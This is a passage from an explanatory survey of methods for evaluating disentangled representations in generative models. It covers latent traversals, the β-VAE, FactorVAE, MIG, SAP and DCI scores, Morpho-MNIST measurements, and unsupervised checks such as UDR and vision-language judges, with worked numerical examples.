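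A geodesic usually changes several components together, so it shows what lies between two images, whereas a traversal is meant to show what one component does. Changing correlated components together, for instance raising v by 0.9 whenever u rises by 1, would probably make the images look better, but nobody could tell from them which of the two components caused a change.

### What the quality of an image says about a component

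A slant component might tilt every digit cleanly when its value is between −2 and 2 but break the strokes apart at 5. The decoder fails at 5, but the component still has a clear meaning over the range where the data lies. A fair test repeats the traversal with codes that pass the checks above. If the strokes still break, or if slant and thickness still change together, the model itself has a problem.

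Some codes in sparse regions still produce good images. In Leeb and colleagues' model of 3D Shapes, two components together stored the floor colour, and the codes formed ten tight clusters, one for each colour. The decoder still produced acceptable scenes from codes well outside the clusters. Kalinin found that a low-density code in an MNIST model can produce a digit that a separate classifier recognises with confidence. Some codes in a gap may even represent real but rare images. In one of Kalinin's calculations, circles and squares were common and rounded squares were rare. With some settings, the rounded square had no region of its own and appeared only in the transition between the other two, so discarding every code in that transition would have removed it.

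A realistic image does not prove that a component is meaningful. *Efficient Flow Matching using Latent Variables* (2025) took codes from a VAE trained on MNIST and moved one component at a time by up to five standard deviations of the posterior. It compared the VAE's own images with those from a more powerful image generator that received the same codes. The generator produced better and more varied digits, but the components were no less entangled. Changing some of them, such as the ninth, still turned one digit into another of similar structure.

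Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) deliberately use a generator this way in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*. Their classifier learns a set of concepts without labels, and another network translates these into codes for a pretrained image generator. Strengthening one concept gave birds yellow heads in clear, lifelike pictures, which are much easier to interpret than the unnatural patterns that earlier methods produced. But the realism comes from the pretrained generator, so the pictures could look just as convincing if the translation had attached the concept to the wrong feature.

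## How well do components match attributes that can be measured?

Viewers can misname a component even when its traversal looks realistic. If a dataset records the true factors of every image, as dSprites and 3D Shapes do, a computer can check the name by comparing the component with those factors. Researchers have proposed several scores for this comparison, and most use the encoder's posterior means as the code.

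### Scores that hold one factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues published a score alongside the β-VAE. It measures how well a classifier can tell from the code which factor a set of images has in common:

1. Pick a factor, such as scale. Generate pairs of images that match in scale and differ randomly in everything else.
2. Encode both images in each pair and take the absolute difference between the codes, component by component.
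3. Average these differences over the pairs, which gives one number per component.
4. Repeat this for many randomly picked factors. Train a linear classifier to predict the factor from the averages, and report its accuracy on new examples.

If one component encodes scale and nothing else, its average is zero whenever the images match in scale, so the classifier only has to identify the component whose average is zero.

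Kim and Mnih found that a model can score 100% without encoding every factor. Their example, which left shape out of the scoring, is the dSprites model mentioned earlier, with three components for position and scale and none for orientation. When the images matched in orientation, all three averages were nonzero, and the classifier learned to answer "orientation" in exactly that case.

The replacement metric, the FactorVAE score, gives the classifier less information. The test fixes one factor over a batch of images, encodes the batch, and divides each component by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. The classifier's only input is which component varies least within the batch, and it predicts the factor that most often went with that component in training. This is a majority vote, so it has no training settings to adjust. A model that ignores orientation can no longer score 100%.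 When orientation is the fixed factor, one of the model's three components varies least by chance, and the classifier wrongly predicts position or scale. If each of the four factors is fixed equally often, such a model can score at most 75%.

The vote takes no account of how much the winning component still varies. Let slant s and thickness t be independent standard Gaussians, and rotate the code by 30 degrees:

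c₁ = 0.87s + 0.5t

c₂ = −0.5s + 0.87t

With slant fixed, c₁ has a variance of 0.25 and c₂ a variance of 0.75. With thickness fixed, the variances swap. The vote is therefore always right and the FactorVAE score is 100%, although traversing either component would change both slant and thickness. The linear classifier in the β-VAE score would also always be right.

The β-VAE score also depends on its settings. Chen and colleagues, who developed the β-TCVAE, computed it for 20 trained VAEs, varying the number of pairs in each average. Using more pairs raised the accuracy, narrowed the gaps between models and changed their order. Kim and Mnih found that the score kept rising as they trained the classifier for longer. Both the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores need sets of images that share one factor while the others vary freely. A drawing program can supply these, but a collection of real images may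 not contain them.

### Scores built from a table of factors and components

The remaining scores need only images with recorded factor values. Each score starts from a table with one row per factor and one column per component, where each entry measures how closely that factor and component are related. The scores differ in how they compute the entries and how they reduce the table to a single number.

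For the mutual information gap (MIG), Chen and colleagues fill the table with mutual information, the number of bits that a component reveals about a factor. The score is

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ)

Here K is the number of factors, vₖ is one of them, and H(vₖ) is its entropy, the number of bits needed to specify its value. The components z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ carry the most and second most information about vₖ.

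For example, if digits are sorted by slant into four equally common bins, specifying a digit's bin takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If one component shares 1.4 bits of information with slant and the next best shares 0.4, the mutual information gap (MIG) is (1.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0.5. If the top two components each share 0.9 bits with slant, the gap is zero. MIG therefore penalises a rotated code, which can spread information about slant across components in this way.

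A MIG of 0.5 is a good result. The best dSprites models that Chen and colleagues trained scored 0.53 (β-TCVAE) and 0.50 (β-VAE), and codes that scored about 0.5 looked disentangled when plotted against the factors. A component would have to take separate, exact values to score 1, but the divergence penalty pulls it towards a smooth Gaussian. Orientation lowers the score further because an ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so no encoder could tell the two orientations apart. The score also depends on how it is estimated. Chen and colleagues used codes sampled from the posteriors, whereas Locatello and colleagues sorted the posterior means into 20 bins. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) also uses 20 bins.

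*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduced the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score. For a numerical factor, each table entry is R², the share of the factor's variance that a straight-line fit to one component explains. For a category such as shape, each entry is the accuracy of a classifier that applies thresholds to the component. Entries for inactive components are set to zero. SAP is the difference between each factor's two highest entries, averaged over the factors. In the code rotated by 30 degrees, the entries for slant are 0.75 and 0.25, so SAP is 0.5, although the classifier scores were at their maximum. A straight-line fit misses curved relationships. If a component recorded how far a digit leans but not in which direction, and left and right leans were equally common, its R²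 with slant would be zero.

MIG and SAP are both calculated one factor at a time, so they can fail to penalize a component that encodes two factors. Suppose slant and thickness each have four bins and one component takes sixteen values, one for each combination. It shares the full 2 bits of information with each factor. If no other component shares any information with either factor, MIG is 1, although this component is completely entangled. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in SAP. It is milder in SAP because one component's R² values for independent factors cannot add up to more than 1.

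*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) defines three separate scores, known together as DCI. In Locatello and colleagues' version, a set of decision trees learns to predict each factor from all the components together, and a table lists how much the predictions rely on each component.

- **Disentanglement** asks whether each component serves one factor. Its importances are rescaled to add up to 1 across the factors, and its score is 1 minus their entropy, in units that make the entropy of an even split equal to 1. The overall score gives more weight to components that matter more for prediction.
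- **Completeness** applies the same calculation to each factor, across the components.
- **Informativeness** is how accurately the code predicts the factors.

These correspond to the modularity, compactness and explicitness described earlier. The table compares four of the scores on three imaginary codes, assuming that the components store the four bins of slant and of thickness exactly.

| Code | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
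|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component for slant, one for thickness | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical components for slant, one for thickness | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| One component for both, one inactive | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the code with two slant components, I assume that the trees use both equally.

Locatello and colleagues also classify MIG and SAP as measures of completeness, and the β-VAE, FactorVAE and DCI disentanglement scores as measures of disentanglement in the narrower sense. A score labelled "DCI" may cover only part of the DCI framework. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) both report the disentanglement score alone, which does not measure how accurately the code predicts the factors.

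### How often the scores disagree

Kim and Mnih compared their score with the β-VAE score over their trained models and found a rank correlation of only 0.444, though they called it fairly high. They also reported a Kendall's correlation of 0.310, which means that, ignoring ties, the two scores ranked a pair of models in the same order about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs and looked for the models that ranked most differently on MIG and the β-VAE score. One model beat 75% of the others on the β-VAE score but only 26% on MIG. It had separated only one factor, scale. Two of its components rotated the shape, in opposite directions, and the β-VAE score does not penalise such duplication.

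Kumar and colleagues found that two measures ranked the same two models in opposite orders on dSprites. Their DIP-VAE-I scored 98.7 on the β-VAE measure, against 95.7 for a β-VAE with a penalty weight of 60, but on SAP the β-VAE scored 0.55 and the DIP-VAE-I 0.19. The traversals also favoured the β-VAE, although its images were hazy blobs. This is weak evidence that SAP is the better measure in general, because Kumar and colleagues designed it after noticing that the β-VAE measure did not match what they saw in traversals.

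Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on 3D Shapes with similar-looking traversals. The first seems twice as good by MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second scores higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77). Across all their models, most of the metrics gave similar rankings on dSprites but only mildly similar ones on several other datasets.

To find out why, Locatello and colleagues separated the two stages of the calculation, filling in the table and computing a score from it. When they computed each score from the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness gave very similar rankings, while DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. When they kept the final step but filled in the table differently, the rankings also changed. For one model, object colour and size appeared more entangled when the table was based on decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour did when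 it was based on mutual information. Repeated calculations agreed closely with 10,000 labelled examples but much less with 100. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI calculation, ideally with both kinds of table.

*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared models trained on 3D Shapes on five scores, with three runs each, and found that the best model depended on the score. DIP-VAE-II came first on DCI (0.867) and the FactorVAE score (0.996), while the β-VAE came first on MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224). DIP-VAE-II was therefore almost perfect on the FactorVAE score but reached at most 0.169 on MIG. This could happen if it spread single factors over several components, which MIG and SAP penalise but DCI and the FactorVAE score allow.

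A low score can also mean that the code contains little information. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that MIG and SAP both break down as a code becomes uninformative. For example, if one component shares 0.1 bits with slant and no other component shares any, the gap is only 0.05, although slant is not spread across components. A heavy divergence penalty could therefore lower MIG either by entangling a factor or by erasing it.

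The same score name can mean different things in different papers, so comparing scores between papers requires checking the formulas first. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) swaps the usual meanings of disentanglement and completeness. It also describes SAP as comparing the best single component with a model that uses all of them, whereas Kumar and colleagues compare the best component with the second best.

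*Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) estimates a direction in the code for each factor and computes versions of the FactorVAE score and MIG along those directions instead of single components. A direction may combine several components. The clinic's code from earlier could therefore score well, because (a + b)/√2 recovers slant exactly even though components a and b both mix slant with thickness. That would be useful to someone willing to work with directions, but component a alone would still not measure slant.

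No single score covers all these cases, so it makes sense to report several. In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) apply LatentVerse, a tool for analysing codes, to medical data. The tool reports DCI, MIG and SAP together.

### Measuring handwritten digits

Lang and colleagues write that current disentanglement scores apply only to synthetic data with known factors. Handwriting is a partial exception, because software can measure some attributes from the image. Castro and colleagues built Morpho-MNIST, which was used in the thin-digit experiment described earlier, to make such measurements.

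A digit of 28 by 28 pixels is too coarse to measure accurately, so the software first enlarges it, typically to 112 by 112. It turns every pixel into either ink or background, with the cut-off at half the brightness range. It then calculates how far each ink pixel is from the nearest edge and finds the skeleton, a thin line along the middle of the strokes. It measures five attributes:

- **Stroke length** is the length of the skeleton, found by adding up the distances between neighbouring skeleton pixels. It approximates the path of the pen.
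- **Stroke thickness**, as in the thin-digit experiment, is twice the skeleton's average distance from the nearest edge.
- **Slant** is the angle by which the digit leans to the right, calculated from the distribution of ink around its centre.
- **Height** is the distance between two horizontal lines that each cut off 1% of the ink, one at the top and one at the bottom.
- **Width** is the horizontal distance between two lines, tilted at the digit's slant, that each cut off 1% of the ink at the sides.

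The formula for slant is

slant = arctan( −S₁₂ / S₂₂ )

To get S₂₂, the software multiplies each pixel's brightness by its squared vertical distance from the centre and adds up the results. For S₁₂, it uses the horizontal distance times the vertical distance. Rows count downwards from the top, so the minus sign makes a rightward lean positive. Take three pixels of brightness 1: one at the centre, one 1 pixel right and 2 up, and one 1 pixel left and 2 down. Then S₁₂ = −4 and S₂₂ = 8, and the slant is arctan 0.5, or about 27 degrees.

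The box's tilted sides keep slant from affecting the measured width. A thin 1 that is 20 pixels tall and slanted at 27 degrees has its top about 10 pixels to the right of its base, so an upright box would measure it as more than 10 pixels wide.

The measurements describe the image and may not reflect the writer's handwriting. Castro and colleagues point out that a digit's thickness in MNIST depends both on the pen and the pressure and on how much the dataset's makers shrank or enlarged the digit.

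### Linking components to the measurements

An ordinary correlation between a component and an attribute can be misleading when components are correlated with each other. Suppose slant has a correlation of 0.8 with component 1 and 0.64 with component 2, and the two components have a correlation of 0.8. Component 2's correlation with slant is exactly what one would expect from its correlation with component 1, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though it makes component 2 seem to encode slant quite well.

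Castro and colleagues therefore use partial correlation, which removes whatever the other components can predict by a linear formula and correlates what is left. To calculate it, list the attribute first, the component of interest second and the remaining components after them. If P is the inverse of their covariance matrix, the partial correlation is

r = −P₁₂ / √(P₁₁ P₂₂)

In the example, component 2 has a partial correlation of zero with slant. Castro and colleagues warn that a component with a value near zero may still be related to the attribute, since it may share the information with other components.

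A high partial correlation can also mislead, because the same component may affect other attributes. In the clinic's code, s = (a + b)/√2, so slant has a partial correlation of 1 with both a and b. Thickness has partial correlations of 1 and −1 with them. The whole table shows that both components affect both attributes, but someone who saw only the value for a and slant might conclude that a measures slant. Castro and colleagues also report MIG for each attribute, which would reveal this mixing.

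### Three tests of InfoGAN

Castro and colleagues applied these measurements to three InfoGAN models. InfoGAN's recognition network, which recovers the code from an image, serves as the encoder.

| Model | Categories | Continuous codes | Binary codes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | Ordinary digits |
| B | 10 | 3 | 0 | Ordinary, thinned and thickened digits |
| C | 10 | 2 | 2 | Ordinary, swollen and fractured digits |

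Model A used the original InfoGAN set-up for MNIST. One continuous code tracked slant, and one category clearly corresponded to the digit 1, which is narrower and has a shorter stroke than the other digits. Thickness was highly entangled. Earlier researchers had named such codes by eye, so measuring them was a useful check, at least for this model.

For model B, Castro and colleagues exaggerated the variation in thickness by thinning some digits' strokes by about 70% and roughly doubling the thickness of others. They applied these changes at random, which made thickness largely independent of the other attributes. They also gave the model an extra continuous code. This time, one continuous code tracked thickness and another tracked slant. The match was still imperfect. The thickness code was also associated with height, since thicker digits tend to be taller, and the categories captured some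 of the slant. The caption to one of the traversals swaps the names of the two codes, so labels can get mixed up even when measurements are available.

Model B had both new data and an extra code, so its results don't show which change made the difference. Training on the new images with only two continuous codes, or on ordinary digits with three, would have helped separate the two explanations.

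Castro and colleagues used Model C to test whether the network could discover local damage. Swelling enlarges the stroke around a random point, and fracturing adds three small breaks. They hoped that the model's two binary codes would record whether each kind of damage was present, but the codes did not, and the model's overall MIG was only 0.05. The extra codes also seemed to make the categories less well separated. People can easily see a broken stroke, but breaks change few pixels, so a separate code for them may be of little use to the network.

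Each result comes from a single model, trained without any tuning. Castro and colleagues caution that the findings may not hold for another run of the same set-up. This is a serious limitation because Kim and Mnih found large differences between InfoGAN runs.

### Testing the encoder and the decoder

The scores for dSprites test only the encoder. Morpho-MNIST can also test the decoder, because its software can measure generated digits the same way it measures real ones.

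To test the encoder, Castro and colleagues ran real test images through the recognition network and compared the codes with the measurements. For the other test, they sampled 1,000 codes, generated an image from each and measured the images. The two sets of partial correlations were almost the same, so the two networks used the codes consistently.

The tests can disagree in other models, as they do for the earlier code whose two components are slant and slant plus thickness. The first component has no ordinary correlation with thickness across real images, but it is correlated with thickness across images decoded from independently sampled components. Partial correlation detects this problem even from real images because it holds the second component fixed, but it cannot detect errors the decoder makes on unfamiliar codes.

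The software will return a thickness even for a smudge or two overlapping digits, so someone testing a VAE should first check that the sampled codes decode to recognisable images. Castro and colleagues measured 10,000 digits generated by a β-VAE with 64 components and found no significant difference between the distribution of these measurements and the distribution for real test digits (p = 0.31). The same test did detect a difference for a GAN with only two inputs. The β-VAE result is some evidence that its digits are realistic overall, but it does not show which component controls which attribute.

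### Attributes missing from the list

All these methods compare components with attributes that somebody chose, and the choice can change the result even for computer-drawn images. Images in dSprites vary in shape, but Chen and colleagues treated shape as noise when they calculated MIG. A model could therefore fail to encode shape without lowering its MIG score.

Castro and colleagues chose attributes that were largely independent and that software could measure reliably. They expected more intricate measurements to overlap with these and to be noisy at MNIST's low resolution. Their reasons are sensible, but the choice favours attributes that are easy to measure over those that people notice. For example, a component might control the total amount of ink, which viewers could reasonably call "boldness", but the measurements would show a mixture of stroke thickness and stroke length.

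A component may also control something not on the list, such as the bar through a 7 that Discond-VAE learned to vary. Such a component would add nothing to the MIG score. Because the bar lengthens the skeleton, the component might correlate weakly with stroke length, and someone relying on the table alone could label it "stroke length", whereas someone looking at the traversal would see the bar appear.

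## How can a component be checked when the true factors are unknown?

Most collections of real images have no recorded factors, and software can measure only a few attributes of handwriting. To check anything else, researchers have mostly looked at traversals. In 2018, Kim and Mnih considered this the only workable option for data without recorded factors, though they found it too slow and subjective a way to rank methods.

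One bad row can reveal a failure, but a clean row is much weaker evidence of success because it comes from one reference image and one trained model. Comparing methods fairly with ten components, 20 reference images, 50 random seeds and three stages of training would take 10 × 20 × 50 × 3 = 30,000 rows per method. At ten seconds a row, those would take about 83 hours to inspect. The stage of training matters because one method may lead only because it learns faster, and the ranking could change with more training.

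Kim and Mnih called for a reliable score that needs no recorded factors, and suggested checking it against scores that do use them. Later researchers largely followed this plan, testing their scores on data with known factors before applying them elsewhere. But a score that works on computer-drawn shapes could still fail on handwriting, where there is little to check it against.

### Picking the best run

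Clean rows are even less informative when researchers publish only their best set. Suppose method A produces a clean set of rows in 10% of training runs and method B in 30%. If a researcher trains a model n times and publishes the best set, the chance that it is clean is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single run.

| Runs tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
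| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |

After 20 runs, both methods will probably have produced at least one good figure, even though B is three times as reliable. Choosing the reference image can hide unreliability in the same way. If a component changes slant cleanly for only one image in five, someone who tries ten random images has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works.

Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, warn that pictures are especially open to cherry-picking when the data has many attributes or the model's output is partly random. They recommend using pictures to support numerical results, not as the main evidence. It would also help to choose the reference images and seeds before training, and to state how many runs the published one was chosen from. Picking the best run is reasonable for someone who needs only one good model, but that run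 then needs to be tested on new reference images, not on the rows of pictures used to choose it.

### Guessing which component changed

Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, use a prediction task instead of a viewer's judgment. They draw two codes that differ in one randomly chosen component, decode both and subtract one image from the other. A network learns from 10,000 such pairs to identify which component changed. The score is its accuracy on pairs it did not train on, averaged over three repeats. The test needs only a decoder, so it also works for GANs.

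The network trains on 1% of the pairs for dSprites and 3D Shapes, and 10% for photographs of faces and pictures of chairs, where the codes have more components. The training set is small because a few examples should be enough for the network to recognise what a disentangled component does, while with thousands it might also learn the complicated effects of an entangled one.

Across β-VAE and CascadeVAE models, this score correlated with the FactorVAE score at 0.818 on 3D Shapes, but only 0.555 on dSprites. Zhu, Xu and Tao traced the lower figure to models with a heavy divergence penalty, which kept position and scale separate but tended to ignore shape and rotation. The prediction task can't detect a missing factor, so these models scored well. Without them, the correlation on dSprites rose to 0.785.

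An entangled component can also pass, because the network only has to recognise the component's effect, which need not be a change in a single attribute. In the clinic's rotated code, changing component a makes slant and thickness rise or fall together, while changing b makes them move in opposite directions. A network that learned this difference could always tell which component had changed, even though each component changes both factors. A component that always leaves the same smudge would also be easy to identify.

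The results for celebrity photographs suggest that this happens in practice. FactorVAE had the highest accuracy, 75.0%, yet Zhu, Xu and Tao saw in its traversals that it mixed smiling with skin texture. They also added predictability to CascadeVAE as a training objective. This raised the prediction score on dSprites from 59.2 to 65.5, but the FactorVAE score rose only from 91.3 to 91.7, which is small compared with the variation between runs. A model can therefore improve on this test without becoming much more disentangled.

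Inactive components also affect the score. If ten of thirty components change nothing, the network can only guess among those ten. Even if it identifies the other twenty perfectly, its accuracy can't exceed 70%. Comparing models with different numbers of inactive components could therefore be misleading.

### Agreement between separately trained models

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) introduces unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), which compares models with each other. UDR assumes that well-disentangled models of the same data resemble each other, while entangled models differ. This assumption draws on Rolínek and colleagues' finding that a VAE favours particular directions for its components. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) describes UDR as a heuristic.

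The method has four steps:

1. Train models with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. Encode the same images with two of the models, and measure how closely each component of one follows each component of the other. Ignore the sign, since one model may store slant from left to right and the other from right to left.
3. Give the pair a high score if every informative component has one strong match and no other matches.
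4. Repeat this with other partners and take the median as the model's score.

If R(a, b) is the strength of the match between component a of one model and component b of the other, the score for the pair is

(1/(d₁ + d₂)) [ Σ_b maxₐ R(a, b)² / Σₐ R(a, b) + Σₐ max_b R(a, b)² / Σ_b R(a, b) ]

Here d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of informative components, and the outer sums cover only those. Duan and colleagues call a component informative if its divergence from the prior exceeds 0.01.

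Suppose two models each have a component for slant and another for thickness. Each component has one match of strength 1 and one of strength 0, so the pair scores 1, whatever order the components are in. If one model's code is rotated by 45 degrees, all four matches have a strength of about 0.7. Each of the four terms is then 0.49/1.4, so the pair scores 0.35.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 3,600 models trained on dSprites and 3D Shapes. Its average rank correlation with four scores that use known factors was 0.54 among models with the same settings and 0.60 across all settings. These correlations were almost as high as the average correlation among the four scores, which was 0.67. UDR's correlation with MIG alone ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the dataset, the type of model and the version of UDR.

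Agreement shows that a result is reproducible, but all the models may have made the same mistake. If every run learned the clinic's components a and b, each pair of runs would score 1. Duan and colleagues limit their claim to datasets that nobody has designed to mislead the model. Zietlow and colleagues' altered images were designed to mislead it, and new runs on them might all learn similar entangled codes.

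UDR has other limitations. It can't pick out the only good model in a group, because no other model resembles it. It does not penalise missing factors, and models that learn only some of the factors often score higher. It also assumes that factors vary along a continuous scale, which digit identity does not.

Scores that use recorded factors penalise a model for dividing the data differently from the list, whereas UDR allows any division that the models share. Duan and colleagues consider this an advantage, since red, green and blue describe colour as validly as hue and saturation do. But people usually think in terms of hue, so a model could score well on UDR even if people would find its components awkward to name.

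When UDR disagreed with the known-factor scores, Duan and colleagues sometimes used traversals to decide between them. A β-TCVAE and a β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751) but different UDR scores (0.444 and 0.607), and the β-VAE's traversals looked better. This comparison supports UDR, but it relies on the visual judgement that UDR was meant to replace. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also compares pairs of models, but examines how they change during training.

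### Measuring the change in each feature

Software can also measure a traversal directly. Lang and colleagues decode a row and calculate the variance of each output feature along it. A feature is a pixel in an image or a column in a table, such as the alcohol content of a wine. Averaging over many rows shows how strongly each component affects each feature. For images, these averages form a heat map for each component, showing where the image changes.

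The variance is closely related to the decoder's derivatives. Let gⱼ(z) be the decoder's output for feature j. If the traversal moves component k by a small amount δ, the output becomes roughly

gⱼ(z) + δ ∂gⱼ/∂zₖ

Only δ varies along the row, so the variance of the feature is about

(∂gⱼ/∂zₖ)² Var(δ)

Suppose a pixel brightens by 0.1 for each unit of a component. A finely spaced grid from −2 to 2 has a variance of about 1.33, so the pixel's variance is about 0.013. A grid from −4 to 4 makes the pixel's variance four times as large, even with the same decoder. Strengths are therefore comparable between components only if their grids have the same spread. Scaling each grid by the posterior standard deviation, as Lang and colleagues did for simulated tables, breaks this condition.

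The approximation holds only for small moves. If a thin stroke sweeps across a pixel during the traversal, the pixel may brighten and then darken. Its derivative at the starting code could be zero even though its variance along the row is large, so the measured variance is more informative in such cases.

Neither the variance nor the squared derivative shows whether a pixel became lighter or darker, so a heat map shows where a component changes the image but not how. Slanting and thickening a vertical stroke both change pixels along its edges, so their heat maps could look alike, even though a viewer could easily tell the traversals apart.

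The method is easier to interpret when the features already have names than when they are pixels, which have no comparable meaning on their own. In data on white wine, one component mainly affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, so Lang and colleagues linked it to acidity.

To average the results over several runs, Lang and colleagues must first match the components, because slant may be the third component in one run and the seventh in another. They take the run with the most informative components as the reference. For each other run, they correlate its components' effects on the features with those of the reference components. They match the most strongly correlated pair, set it aside and repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold, then match any leftover components at random.

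This greedy procedure can miss the best overall match. Suppose reference component 1 has correlations of 0.90 and 0.85 with components A and B of another run, and reference component 2 has correlations of 0.80 and 0.20. The procedure matches 1 with A, which leaves 2 with B at 0.20, although matching 1 with B and 2 with A would give 0.85 and 0.80. The threshold for MNIST was only 0.3, so the averaged heat maps may combine components that do rather different things.

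### A single number for separation

Lang and colleagues summarise the table of effects in a latent space separation index from 0 to 1, which is the product of three parts:

- **Coverage** is the share of features on which at least one component has a strong effect. An effect is strong if it is among the p largest in the table, where p is the number of features.
- **Use of components** is (K_eff − 1)/(K_max − 1), up to a limit of 1. K_max is the largest number of informative components in any run, and K_eff is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the strong effects. If two components have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, K_eff is about 1.22 and this part is only 0.22.
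- **Separation** compares every pair of components. It adds up the absolute differences between their effects on each feature and divides by the total of their effects.

The separation part measures whether components act on different features, not whether they control different factors. Suppose slant has effects of 4, 4, 2 and 0 on four groups of pixels, and thickness has effects of 4, 4, 0 and 2. The differences add up to 4 and the effects to 20, so the separation is only 0.2, even if each component controls its factor perfectly. Two components that each redrew a different half of the digit would have a separation of 1, whether or not anyone could name what they did.

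Lang and colleagues compared the index with known-factor scores on two simulated tables. The comparison used a version of the index that takes the true factors into account. These are the results for the table with 15 columns and four factors:

| Model | Separation index | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues' model | 0.963 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.811 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
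| DIP-VAE-II | 0.780 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| VAE | 0.703 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.661 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| β-VAE | 0.405 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

In the table, a higher index does not always go with higher scores, although the paper describes the relationship as consistently monotonic. The β-VAE comes last on the index but third on the FactorVAE score. Across the six models, the index has a rank correlation of about 0.89 with the β-VAE score but only 0.46 with the FactorVAE score. For the table with 100 columns, the index and both known-factor measures ranked the β-VAE last. Four models had perfect scores on both measures, so these measures could not show whether the index ranked those four correctly.

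Lang and colleagues also calculated the index from the encoder's side, using a regression that predicts each component from the features. In the 15-column data, this raised the β-VAE's result from 0.405 to 0.972, so the conclusion about that model depends almost entirely on which side the index is calculated from.

On MNIST, the best index was 0.184. It was low partly because the digits fit in a box covering about half of each image, so the coverage of 0.453 could hardly have been much higher. But inactive components had also inflated the index, because a component that affects no pixels counts as perfectly separated from every informative one. When Lang and colleagues included only the informative components, the index fell to 0.096. Their model still ranked first, although some of its components turned one digit into another.

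### Swap tests and pretrained judges

The benchmark by Barami and colleagues covers video, audio and other sequences. One of its procedures exchanges some components between two samples, decodes the results and uses a pretrained network to identify which attribute changed. Repeating this with different components shows which ones correspond to, for example, hair colour or movement. The exchanged values come from real samples, but the new combinations may still be unlike real data.

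After matching components to attributes, researchers hold one attribute's components fixed and replace the rest. The judge should still recognise the original value of that attribute every time, but should recognise the original values of the other attributes only as often as expected by chance. For animated characters with six hair types, the judge should recognise the original hair about 17% of the time when the hair components are replaced.

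A judge trained on a dataset's labels can recognise only the attributes in those labels. On MNIST, a digit classifier could detect that a 3 had become an 8, but not that its slant had changed. For video without labels, Barami and colleagues use a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text. It describes the differences between pairs of samples, and a language model groups the descriptions into attributes. The procedure discards attributes that rarely come up, and the vision-language model then chooses a value for each remaining attribute from a fixed list. The labels therefore reflect the model's vocabulary, and an unusual factor may be left out before the test begins.

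Barami and colleagues compared the judge model's labels with human ones for 100 interview clips. The labels agreed on sex in every clip and on background in 92%, but on lighting in only 72% and shirt colour in 63%. If the judge's errors on shirt colour are independent across clips and a swap leaves the shirt unchanged, it will label both the original and the decoded clip correctly only 40% of the time (0.63²). Its labels could therefore wrongly show a change in up to 60% of such swaps.

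The judge's random errors average out over many swaps, but its systematic errors do not. If the judge tends to call a blue shirt black in dim light, a component that controls only lighting will also seem to control shirt colour. More trials would make this false result look more reliable. A judge that has to choose a label from a list will also give one to an unrecognisable smudge.

On two computer-generated video datasets, six methods ranked almost the same whether they were scored with the vision-language model or with the true labels. This is good evidence that the model can be used to compare methods on simple images. It does not show that each component received the right name, because errors that affect all the methods similarly leave the ranking unchanged. On real interview videos, the benchmark's best method produced blurred faces and mixed the person's sex with the background, so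 the procedure has not yet been tested on a successful model of real faces.

### Asking a model to name the row

A vision-language model can also propose a name for a component from its traversal, without a list of candidate names. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4-vision in *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models*. They trained three types of VAE, each with six components, on MNIST, dSprites and 3D Shapes. For each component, they made a row of eleven images by varying its value from −3 to 3. They asked GPT-4-vision to explain each row several times and measured how similar the answers were. If the average similarity was below 0.7434, the system reported no clear explanation.

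They chose this threshold using human judgements of whether each row had a visible pattern. At the threshold, the system accepted 93.9% of the rows with a pattern and none of those without one. But the reported rates are consistent with a test of only 54 rows, 49 with a pattern and five without. Five rows are too few to show how often the system would invent a name for a meaningless component.

Consistent answers can also share the same error. When a row mixed several factors, GPT-4-vision typically named only one. It often mistook other changes for colour and was poor at detecting changes in scale, position and orientation. In one 3D Shapes row, it reported a change in background colour when the wall's orientation had changed. The answers became less consistent as entanglement increased, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign. But if a component changed slant and thickness together and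 the model answered "slant" every time, the system would present an entangled component as a clear concept. Newer models may detect these changes better, but repeated answers from one model would still share its biases.

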